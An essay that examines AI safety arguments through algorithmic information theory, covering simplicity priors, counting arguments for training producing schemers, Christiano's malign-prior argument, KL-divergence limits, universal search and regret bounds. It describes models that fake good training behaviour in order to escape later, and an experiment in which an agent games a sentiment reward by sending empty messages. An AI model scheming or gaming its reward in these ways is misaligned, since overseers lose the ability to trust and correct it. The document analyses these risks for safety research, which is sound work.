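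The opposite reward function is harder to dismiss. If replacing "largest" with "smallest" adds nothing to the description's length, the odds between what a person wants and its exact opposite are even. If it adds 20 bits, the odds are about a million to one, and the language determines which of the two is favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share such assumptions already, since they often agree about each other's motives. Adding these assumptions puts the missing information into the prior on purpose, so that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

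### The argument that training produces schemers

A schemer is a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for the sake of a goal that extends beyond the training episode. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. A model that wants coins within the episode will do well. So will one that wants to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, if it realises that poor performance would lead its trainers to change its goal. According to the counting argument, far more goals lead to scheming than fit the training directly, so training will probably produce a schemer.

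Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes a version of the simplicity argument based on description length. He treats the length of a model's algorithm as the sum of the lengths of its world model, its planning method and its goal. If the first two are the same for every candidate model, only the goal affects which algorithm is shorter. A model that truly has the goal its designers intended needs a specific and perhaps complicated one, whereas a schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest.

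Carlsmith is wary of treating all goals as equally likely. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, training could overcome that ratio in 100 steps if each step of gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment that trains a network, can halve the set of remaining goals. A large training run may have more than a million steps. He gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy counting argument", that so many routes lead to scheming that it deserves substantial probability unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

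Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions because the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers, which saw only 992 of the 100 million possible input pairs. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers for most of the other pairs, yet networks do generalise to new sums. Networks are also capable of fitting their training data without generalising. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that were almost perfect on their training data and little better than chance on new data. Many of these had weights close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

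Several commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replied that a proper count has to weight each goal by its simplicity. A weighted count does predict that networks generalise, because more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple function than a complicated one. One commenter called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. For example, a million goals that each take 50 bits to describe have about the same total weight as one goal that takes 30 bits.

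The reply answers the addition example, but it relies on a weighted count, and the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that if a language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use intuitions about simplicity to predict what training will produce.

Their own conclusion, that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, isn't well supported either. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is improbable. They do mention some evidence that it is, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape. But they don't calculate the 0.1 per cent figure from this evidence.

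### How many bits separate the rival goals?

Carlsmith roughly estimates how many more parameters a model would need for an honest goal than for a scheming one. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. The concept of honesty then takes about a million parameters at most. But a schemer also needs that concept, if only to fake honesty, so the comparison should count only the parameters needed to point to an existing concept and make it the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, an honest goal would need at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest scheming goal, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

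Carlsmith concludes that the advantage of a simpler goal is probably tiny, and he expects it to be outweighed by the extra thinking a schemer has to do, such as deciding to play along and checking whether the time has come to escape. This makes sense if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work. Carlsmith finds that account the most convincing, but he also considers the possibility that training favours simple algorithms for their own sake. If it did so as a simplicity prior does, a 50-bit advantage would be overwhelming, because it would make the simpler goal 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times more likely, all else equal.

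It's also unclear which goal the 50 bits would favour. That depends on which concepts have short labels, which in turn depends on how the network stores concepts. The storage scheme plays the role of the reference machine here. If concepts that matter in training get short labels, the intended goal should have one of the shortest. If hydrogen has the shortest label, then even if training was all about gold coins, the argument implies that the model's goal will be to maximise hydrogen, a prediction Carlsmith doubts. Switching to a formal measure of description length wouldn't settle which goal is favoured, because two ordinary programming languages could rank the goals in opposite orders.

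The 50-bit figure comes from a thought experiment about storage. Researchers could measure how strongly training favours one goal over another directly, without a reference machine, by training the same network many times from different random starting points and counting how often each goal appears. If one goal appears 1,000 times as often as another, training favours it by about 10 bits. Measuring a 50-bit difference this way would take around 10¹⁵ runs, but a handful would be enough to show which goal training favours.

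A schemer gives the right answers in training, which makes its goals hard to tell apart from the intended ones. Researchers can distinguish goals more easily in simple systems whose surroundings they can change. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data.

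### Is the universal prior malign?

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that schemers might influence even Solomonoff's predictor. Some of the short programs it uses simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of these. Such beings could guess that predictors in other universes use programs like theirs. They could then output the same data that one of these predictors has received, so that it gives their program more weight, and insert a false prediction when it serves their interests.

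This works only if the program containing the beings is about as short as a direct description of our world, or shorter. A direct description must give the laws of physics and specify where in the universe the data come from. Christiano thought that specifying the location took enough bits that a shorter description might be possible. The beings could save some of those bits by concentrating on places where people make important decisions.

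Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rebut this argument and five others that an AI trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. They point out that the beings have to choose which world to imitate from some range of important and exploitable worlds, and that a program could select from the same range directly, without the beings. Cohen and Hutter claim this program is much simpler, because it doesn't have to describe intelligent beings or their reasons for putting effort into such a speculative scheme. Both programs still have to specify the right world and the right place in it, so including the beings doesn't shorten that part of the program. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own experience as well.

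The argument about location seems right, but the claim that leaving out the beings makes the program shorter is less certain. The direct program needs a definition of "important and exploitable", which could be long. A simulation of very simple physics might produce beings who work out the definition themselves, so the program wouldn't have to include it. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate either length in bits.

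The estimate would have to be quite accurate. Suppose the program with the beings is 100 bits longer than the best honest one. Both programs predict the same data until the critical moment, so their relative odds don't change, and the predictor then gives the false output a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If the program with the beings is instead 10 bits shorter, that probability is about 99.9 per cent. Changing the programming language could easily shift the difference in length from one of these values to the other. Solomonoff's bound on the total number of mistakes holds in both cases, but the beings may need to cause only one mistake, and they choose when.

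In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he used to, though he still has many reservations. Solomonoff's predictor does not build in the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts, and he thinks this error could make it vulnerable to attack. A commenter on the post suggested studying a version limited to programs below a fixed length and running time. This version keeps the bound on mistakes and remains roughly independent of the choice of machine. The time limit would also exclude any program that has to simulate a universe first, unless the limit were enormous.

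Cohen and Hutter also compare descriptions to argue that an imitator is unlikely to contain a schemer. Such a network would need one part that works out what a human would do and another part that schemes. During training, the scheming part would always approve the other part's answer. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training should replace the scheming part with the constant. They accept that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture. Their reassurance also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious danger.

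### Why a limit on divergence can be cheap to satisfy

Developers of language models usually train a model to imitate human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. To keep it from drifting into strange behaviour, they penalise its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the imitator. This is the average, over the actions the new model takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an action to the imitator's. If the imitator does something with probability q, the minimum divergence needed to make the new model certain to do it is log₂(1/q) bits. That minimum is about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million behaviour and infinite for a behaviour to which the imitator gives zero probability.

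The penalty would therefore be an excellent safeguard if the imitator gave zero probability to everything a trusted person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ideal Bayesian imitator doesn't do this. It is uncertain how people would act in a new situation, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take, and it gives more to the simpler ones.

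Their proof takes an event E that has never happened and a policy π* that earns close to the maximum reward. For every hypothesis ν about how people behave, there is another hypothesis ν′ that matches ν until E happens and follows π* from then on. The program for ν′ is longer than the program for ν by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d bits.

Here U is the reward to be maximised, s is a numerical target in the search for π*, and d is a constant for the code that carries out the search. Since E has never happened, ν and ν′ have made identical predictions so far, and their odds have not changed from the prior. The imitator therefore gives the altered hypotheses at least about 2^(−Δ) of its total weight. Once E happens, the agent can follow π* for as long as it likes with a total penalty of about Δ bits.

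More training data barely helps. It can only make simple unprecedented events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A small constant is worrying here because it means an agent can misbehave with little divergence. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, since it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements, but these are still likely to take hundreds of bits in an ordinary programming language. Δ is only an upper limit on the divergence needed, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an agent could misbehave with only 30 bits. However, many developers penalise divergence separately for each token (a word or part of a word). An agent that diverges by 0.01 bits per token diverges by 10,000 bits over a million tokens, which is enough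 to encode quite a long program. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence.

They also ran an experiment with small budgets. The imitator was Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral, and got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The budget for the whole conversation was either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

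The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few messages, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more empty ones. The agent allowed 20 nats could keep this up reliably, while the one allowed 10 had only moderate success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose Mixtral's original teacher over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent.

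With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always show a behaviour that the imitator shows in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator while moving much further from the people the imitator copied. However, they didn't count real conversations, and they acknowledge a gap between the experiment and the theorem. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising strategies in general have short descriptions. It does show that an agent can find a simple, unhuman behaviour and adopt it consistently while staying close to the imitator.

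One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator can't do anything that the demonstrator would never do.

The prior also matters here, because keeping the true hypothesis in the set with probability 1 − δ requires an inclusion threshold below δ times that hypothesis's prior weight. If its description takes 1,000 bits, the threshold is below 10⁻³⁰¹, so the set may be vast and its members may often disagree. Requests for help do eventually become rare, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the method.

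### Do real networks favour simple functions?

These arguments matter for trained systems only if training resembles a simplicity prior to some degree. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, looked at what happens when random inputs go into a fixed map. For many maps, the probability of getting the output x obeys approximately

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b),

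where K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, often based on how far a compression program can shrink it. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. For a neural network, the input is a random setting of the parameters and the output is the function that the network then computes.

The upper limit on a function's probability depends heavily on a. An extra 50 bits of complexity lowers the limit by a factor of about 10¹⁵ if a is 1, but by a factor of only 32 if a is 0.1. Unlike the constant in the invariance theorem, a and b can be estimated. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) notes that a little sampling is usually enough to fit them, and that researchers can often predict them without sampling. But the fitted values apply to one map and one measure of complexity. A compression program can estimate the complexity of a table of outputs,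 but there is no obvious way to use one on a goal such as honesty.

The formula also gives only an upper bound on an output's probability. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), a simple output can have a probability far below that bound. A scheming goal that is simpler than an honest one therefore has a higher bound but could still be less likely. The bound requires the map to be simple compared with its typical outputs. The code that defines a modern network probably takes thousands of bits, so an approximation that ignores this code can't resolve a difference of 50 bits. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that there is also no complete account of which maps are biased toward simple outputs.

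The best recent evidence about networks comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). The study accurately predicted which Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, networks would learn. It did this by combining each function's probability before training, which depends on the network's architecture, with an estimate of how well the function fits the data. The bias towards simple functions exactly offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Roughly, each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions and halves the probability of each, so every level of complexity starts with about the same total probability. Training on data from a simple rule then shifts probability towards simple functions.

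This explains why an unweighted count goes wrong, as Belrose and Pope said it did. It also supports the commenters who replied that the calculation has to include both the number of functions in each class and their simplicity, since a large class of complicated functions can start with as much total weight as a small class of simple ones. But Mingard and colleagues could make their prediction because functions differed in how well they fitted the data. An honest model and a successful schemer fit the training data equally well, so the prediction would depend entirely on the network's initial bias between them. A measurement on Boolean functions doesn't provide that bias for a large language model.

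## What is it worth to be within a constant factor of the fastest algorithm?

Universal search looks for the solution to a problem by running all possible programs. Each extra bit of program length doubles the search time, just as each extra bit of description length halves a hypothesis's probability in a simplicity prior. Theorems about universal search show that one fixed procedure is as fast as the best program for a task, apart from constants, even if nobody has discovered that program. These theorems can make it seem that the hard part of building an intelligent machine is done and only efficiency is left. They also encourage people to treat constant factors as acceptable, including the factor by which safety measures slow a system down.

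### Running every program at once

Suppose you have two methods for solving a puzzle and don't know which is faster. *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes running both side by side and stopping when either finishes. Each method gets half the computer's time, so you wait at most twice as long as the faster one would have taken alone.

In 1973 Leonid Levin extended this idea to all programs. His method, Levin search, works on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. A program p of l(p) bits gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the running time. The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, so these fractions add up to at most 1. Whenever a program produces an output, the search checks it, and stops at the first correct answer.

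Suppose p needs t steps to produce a correct answer and have it checked. Since p gets one step in every 2^(l(p)), it has had its t steps by the time the whole search has taken 2^(l(p))·t. Another program may have succeeded earlier, so the search takes at most

2^(l(p))·t steps.

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest. The factor 2^(l(p)) doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so it disappears in big-O notation.

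An ordinary computer has to run the programs in turn. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in rounds, with a budget of 2 steps, then 4, then 8. In a round with budget T, each program p whose length l(p) is at most log₂ T bits runs for T·2^(−l(p)) steps. The rounds up to and including this one take less than 2T steps in total, and because the budget doubles each round, T may be up to twice the budget p needed to finish. Working in rounds therefore multiplies the running time by at most another factor of 4.

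That factor is tiny compared with 2^(l(p)), where l(p) is the length of program p in bits. If the best program is 100 bits long and takes a microsecond, the theorem still holds, but its bound on Levin search's running time is about three million times the age of the universe. It is an open question whether P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it does, Levin search already finds those solutions in polynomial time, which makes it fast in the theoretical sense but doesn't make anyone's computer more useful.

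The same reasoning can make a terrible search look as good as a reasonable one. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) compares Levin's method with a cruder one that gives the first program half of the steps, the second half of the remainder, and so on. If the millionth program is the one that works, the crude search can be slower than that program by a factor of 2^1,000,000, a number with about 300,000 digits. Levin's factor would be around a trillion, up to a constant factor. Yet the two methods are asymptotically equivalent, because Levin search is one of the programs on the crude method's list and so gets a fixed share of the steps.

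### Hutter's algorithm and its constants

Levin search can't handle tasks whose answers are hard to check. Hutter's 2002 algorithm avoids this limitation by searching for proofs. It starts with a program p* that does the task, however slowly, and runs three processes side by side.

Process A gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that some program p always gives the same output as p* and that its running time on an input x never exceeds a limit t_p(x). Process B also gets 10 per cent, and it calculates these limits for the current input to find the program with the lowest one. Process C gets the other 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest limit found so far for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, starting again each time, until a run finishes.

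Hutter proves that for every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_t(x) + c_p,

where time_t(x) is the time it takes to calculate the limit t_p(x). The 5 comes from process C, whose restarts cost up to a factor of 4 and which has only four-fifths of the time. The other constants don't depend on x:

c_p = 40·2^(L+1)·O(L²) and d_p = 40·2^m,

where L is the length of the proof and m is the combined length of p and the program that calculates its limit, both in bits.

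Most of c_p is time spent waiting for process A. There can be almost 2^(L+1) proofs of L bits or fewer, and checking each one takes up to about L² steps. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is as much information as about 125 characters of text, the factor 40·2^(L+1) in c_p is about 10^303. The quadratic factor multiplies that by at least a million if its hidden constant is 1 or more. A computer running at a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps.

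Process C runs p* until process A finds something, so on any input a real computer could handle, the asymptotically fastest algorithm will likely just run the program you already had, up to five times slower. Suppose p* is the obvious method for multiplying matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster method has a 1,000-bit proof. The theorem guarantees an improvement only for matrices with more than 10^100 rows.

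Hutter avoids O() notation where he can because it can be "severely misleading", and points out that 10^42 = O(1). He also shows that giving process C more of the time lowers the visible constant from 5 to just above 4, but makes c_p and d_p larger. He notes that the procedure has to spend the time c_p only once if it remembers its place in the list of proofs. This doesn't help in practice, because c_p is too long for anyone to complete even once.

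A corollary of the theorem is that the fastest program for a task is also among the shortest that provably do it, because the whole search procedure adds only a fixed amount of code to the shortest such program. On its own, the corollary could mislead someone into thinking that fast, capable systems will tend to be simple, because it leaves out the c_p steps the short program must spend finding a long one before it becomes fast. Hutter says that longer programs save at most a finite number of steps, and here that number could be 10^303.

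### Making the search smaller

Versions of universal search work when they search a restricted set of programs. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues used Levin search to look for neural networks with short descriptions that generalise well, and Hutter cites this work as proof that a method with a tremendous constant can still solve hard problems "when handled with care". *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* adds that universal search has inspired practical methods that are optimal within a limited set of programs and only slightly slower than the best program in that set. The simplest case is running two planning methods side by side.

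In 1985, Ray Solomonoff suggested another way to shrink the constant, which Chedid thinks deserves more attention. People draw on earlier solutions when they meet a new problem, and a search could do the same by keeping a library of them. If the library holds about a thousand routines, naming one takes 10 bits. A program that needed 2,000 bits when written from scratch might then be three calls to the library, or 30 bits, and the factor would fall from 2^2000 to about a billion. By the invariance theorem, adding the library changes description lengths by at most a constant, but that constant determines whether the search finishes.

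Hutter hoped that better theorem-provers could replace the exhaustive search through proofs, and something like this has since happened. The AI model that found OpenAI's integer multiplication algorithm in 2026 didn't have to go through every shorter proof first, and volunteers could still check the result by computer. The useful methods still propose candidates and check them, but they lose Hutter's guarantee, because a search that skips most candidates may skip the best one.

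### Is intelligence solved apart from efficiency?

AIXI, the ideal agent whose behaviour depends heavily on its prior, can't run on any computer. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) therefore constructs a computable version, AIXItl. By Hutter's measure, it is at least as good as any agent whose program has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per decision, and comes with a short enough proof that it never overestimates the reward it will get. AIXItl first searches for these proofs. At each decision, it then runs every program that has one and follows the program that predicts the highest reward.

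According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the set-up takes on the order of P²·2^P steps, where P is the maximum proof length, and each decision takes on the order of 2^l·t steps. For agents of up to one kilobyte, 2^l is about 10^2408.

Hutter concludes that he has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". He accepts that this isn't a practical solution and that AIXItl could run only in toy environments. But he argues that a formal theory is often a great step towards solving a problem, even if no computer can implement it.

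His discussion of encryption suggests how large a difficulty the word "mere" can describe. A public key determines the secret factors needed to read a message, so a very short program can describe how to decrypt it. AIXI has unlimited computation and therefore needs hardly any data to learn decryption. Measured by the data needed, codebreaking is easy, but AIXItl could not find the factors in any practical amount of computing time. The theory covers how much an agent must observe but not how much it must calculate, and most of the work of building an AI system goes into the calculation.

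For the same reason, a proof that some ideal agent is safe wouldn't settle how to build a safe one. Perfect chess is trivial with unlimited computation, and a perfect player never loses a won position. But this can't be used to predict which blunders a real chess program will make, because those come from the shortcuts it takes to choose a move in time. Hutter expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI, "in some sense", as t, l and the permitted proof length all tend to infinity, but this limit also comes without a rate.

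Another difficulty is that no amount of computing power can make up for a flawed or missing specification of the task. Levin search stops at the first output that passes the check, so an output that exploits a flaw in the check counts as a solution. Hutter's algorithm needs an exact statement of the task, and he says his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Nobody has an exact statement of what it means for an AI system to do what people intend.

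I think Hutter is right that precision is valuable, though, and the best evidence is AIXI's failures. Because AIXI is defined exactly, Leike and Hutter could prove that a bad prior can trap the agent forever, and Orseau could prove that it sometimes stops exploring too early. These failures occur even with unlimited computation, so faster computers won't fix them. A flaw in the ideal agent is usually more useful to designers than a guarantee about it.

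### When safety costs a constant factor

Under the conventions of complexity theory, a safe AI system that needs ten times as much computation as an unsafe one is equally efficient, though its customers would probably consider it less efficient.

In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) sets a much stricter standard. Whatever type of AI turns out to work, researchers should be able to build an aligned version that is nearly as efficient, and this should remain true as the technology improves. Otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems will grow in influence. Society then has a legal and political problem, whose difficulty depends on how much less efficient the aligned version is.

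*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures the alignment tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. Even 10 per cent might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. The essay's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, although the products also differed in other ways.

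The tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment makes a system more competitive. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and human evaluators preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But customers want a system that follows instructions and will pay for it. They may not notice any benefit from a measure that prevents a rare disaster, in which case any slowdown or expense it adds only makes the system less competitive.

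One way to judge a constant factor is to convert it into a delay. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a safe system with a tenfold overhead would be about three years and four months behind its unsafe rival. A thousandfold overhead would put it ten years behind. Whether three years is tolerable depends on what the rival can do in that time and on whether anyone can stop its developers from using it.

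Some researchers hope for a safety overhead that grows more slowly than the system's own computation, so that safety takes a shrinking fraction of the total. This is better than a constant-factor overhead, but it is also an asymptotic standard. Suppose safety doubles the computation that today's system needs, and the added computation then grows as the 0.9th power of the system's own. The overhead shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the system's computation, but it falls to 10 per cent only when systems use ten billion times as much computation as today.

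Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, uses a weaker definition of success that doesn't require a safe system to compete with extremely incautious actors, and he is willing to give up some of AI's benefits for safety. If enforceable rules bound every developer, a tenfold slowdown might be acceptable. The slowdown would still have to be small enough for governments and companies to keep to the rules, and that depends on politics as much as on algorithms.

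A large factor can also be acceptable for AI systems that don't have to compete in a market. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* considers systems that do alignment research. If the research for a new model would cost 1 per cent of the model's development budget without any tax, a tax of 1,000 per cent raises it to only 11 per cent, and the essay suggests that a factor of 10 or even 100 could be acceptable. It adds that the tax must not rise much between generations of models, because the costs would then compound. If the factor doubled with each generation, a factor of 2 in the first would exceed 1,000 by the tenth.

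## Does low regret rule out catastrophe?

Regret bounds are the standard guarantee for systems that learn while they act. They are often more useful than theorems about universal search, because many give an explicit rate and some have small constants. A safety argument can use a regret bound to show that an agent will soon do almost as well as possible, but whether this rules out disasters depends on what the bound compares the agent with and how it counts a disaster.

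### Regret and the no-regret guarantee

A learner's regret is how much less reward it collects than a comparison policy over the same period. If the comparison policy would have collected 900 over 1,000 steps and the learner collected 850, its regret is 50. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average regret per step tends to zero. Theorists call a guarantee of sublinear regret a no-regret guarantee, although total regret may keep growing forever. If regret is at most √T, for example, the total can reach 1,000 after a million steps and 10,000 after a hundred million, while the average falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

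The constants can be modest. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of k options and sees only the result of its choice. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) quotes a regret bound of √(7Tk·ln k) after T rounds for EXP3, an algorithm for this problem, when each loss is between 0 and 1. With ten options, the bound is about 12.7√T. It is uninformative for the first 161 rounds, because regret cannot exceed T in T rounds, but after a million rounds it limits the average regret to about 1.3 per cent of the maximum.

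In environments with many states, the good regime can start much later. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "burn-in cost" to mean the amount of data an algorithm needs before its regret matches the best possible rate. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites an earlier algorithm that is provably optimal only when T is at least S⁶A⁴ times a further factor, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states and ten actions, S⁶A⁴ is already 10¹⁶. Researchers have since removed this burn-in cost with a better algorithm, but only for episodic learning, in which the environment restarts at regular intervals. If the environment can't restart, a better algorithm may not exist.

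### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Hell is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the lost reward.

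*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that traps make sublinear regret impossible without further assumptions. In the first environment, action a gives reward 1 at every step, while action b sends the agent to a state that gives reward 0 forever. In the second, the actions swap roles. If the agent starts with a with probability p, its expected regret is at least about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least about T/2 in one of them. Extra time doesn't help, because the agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking an action that may trap it forever.

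*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a similar result for planners whose learned model predicts only the average outcome of an action. The planner can reach its goal by a short crossing or a longer detour. In one of two environments, the crossing leaves it stuck with probability p. The model's average predictions are the same in both environments, so the planner behaves the same way in both and must lose time in at least one. If an episode lasts 1,000 units of time, the crossing takes 100, and p is 0.1, the expected losses in the two environments add up to at least 45 units.

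### How standard bounds get around traps

Most theorems about regret assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) discusses UCRL, a standard algorithm whose regret bound requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. UCRL treats states it has never visited as if they give the maximum reward, so it tries to reach them. If the designers' list of states includes one that can't be reached, UCRL may keep trying, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of time steps, T. Lists that include unreachable states are common. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but it never occurs in a game that starts with a full wall.

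Fruit and colleagues designed an algorithm that handles unreachable states, and they describe it as the first to explore efficiently in any finite Markov decision process (an environment with a finite list of states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action). But their analysis assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from anywhere it can go, so it doesn't cover environments with places the agent can enter and never leave.

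In environments without unreachable states, the best algorithms have regret that eventually grows only as fast as log T. The paper also proves that when some states may be unreachable, no algorithm can achieve this rate without first going through a period in which regret grows in proportion to T. The length of that period is exponential in the parameters of the environment, and regret observed during it would show no sign of the logarithmic rate.

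Another approach allows traps but compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. Arora and colleagues give an extreme example. From the second round on, the learner loses 1 per round if its first action was y and 0 otherwise. A learner that starts with y can never recover, yet its standard regret is zero, because standard regret keeps the learner's actual history and changes only the current action, and after y every action has the same loss.

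Arora and colleagues therefore propose policy regret, which compares the learner's results with those it would have had by following the other policy from the start. In their example, the policy regret is about pT, where p is the probability that the learner starts with y. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the effects of actions can last indefinitely. If the effects of each action end after m rounds, a modified EXP3 has policy regret of order T^(2/3), but the bound includes a factor of m + 1. With m = 1,000 and the other constants set to 1, the bound is vacuous for the first billion rounds.

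Some definitions of regret for episodic learning have the same gap. If a robot breaks its arm in the third episode, they compare its performance in the fourth with that of the best policy for a robot whose arm is already broken. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to have low regret in this sense across a general enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A regret bound can also treat a disaster as one bounded loss. Like any limit on average loss, it then allows some of the worst outcomes, even if the agent is not in a trap. If a delivery robot kills a pedestrian and then carries on delivering parcels, the death is irreversible, but the robot's future rewards may be unaffected.

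A bound without these gaps would be strong evidence of safety. Suppose the best policy gets a reward of 1 on every step, and a trap gives 0 forever. An agent that falls into the trap during the first half of a T-step run then has regret of at least T/2. If expected regret, measured against following the best policy from the start, is at most √T, the probability of falling in that early is at most 2/√T, or 0.2 per cent over a million steps. Such a bound is hard to prove for an agent that doesn't know where the traps are.

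### An agent that has to try everything

Some researchers have hoped for a weaker guarantee that holds in every computable environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward, suitably discounted, approaches the best it could get from its current position. The strong version requires the difference to tend to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the difference's average over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent in a trap satisfies this definition, because no policy would do better from there. They also prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is likely to be destroyed or incapacitated.

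For the proof, suppose an agent keeps returning to some situation, such as standing near a cliff, but only ever tries a certain plan there nine times. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the tenth try, then gives the maximum reward forever. Since the agent never makes the tenth try, its experience is the same in both environments. In the imaginary one, it misses the chance to get maximum reward forever every time it stands near the cliff, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The same argument works for any finite number of tries, so a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

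The possibility of an imaginary heaven means that the agent can never stop exploring, whereas under the dogmatic prior that Leike and Hutter built, the threat of an imaginary hell kept the agent from exploring.

If one of the plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time it is tried, the chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. The theorem is that, with probability 1, a strongly optimal agent is either destroyed or eventually loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer destroy itself would have lost many other abilities too. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents. Both results apply to any event, such as the agent starting a fire, and not only to its destruction.

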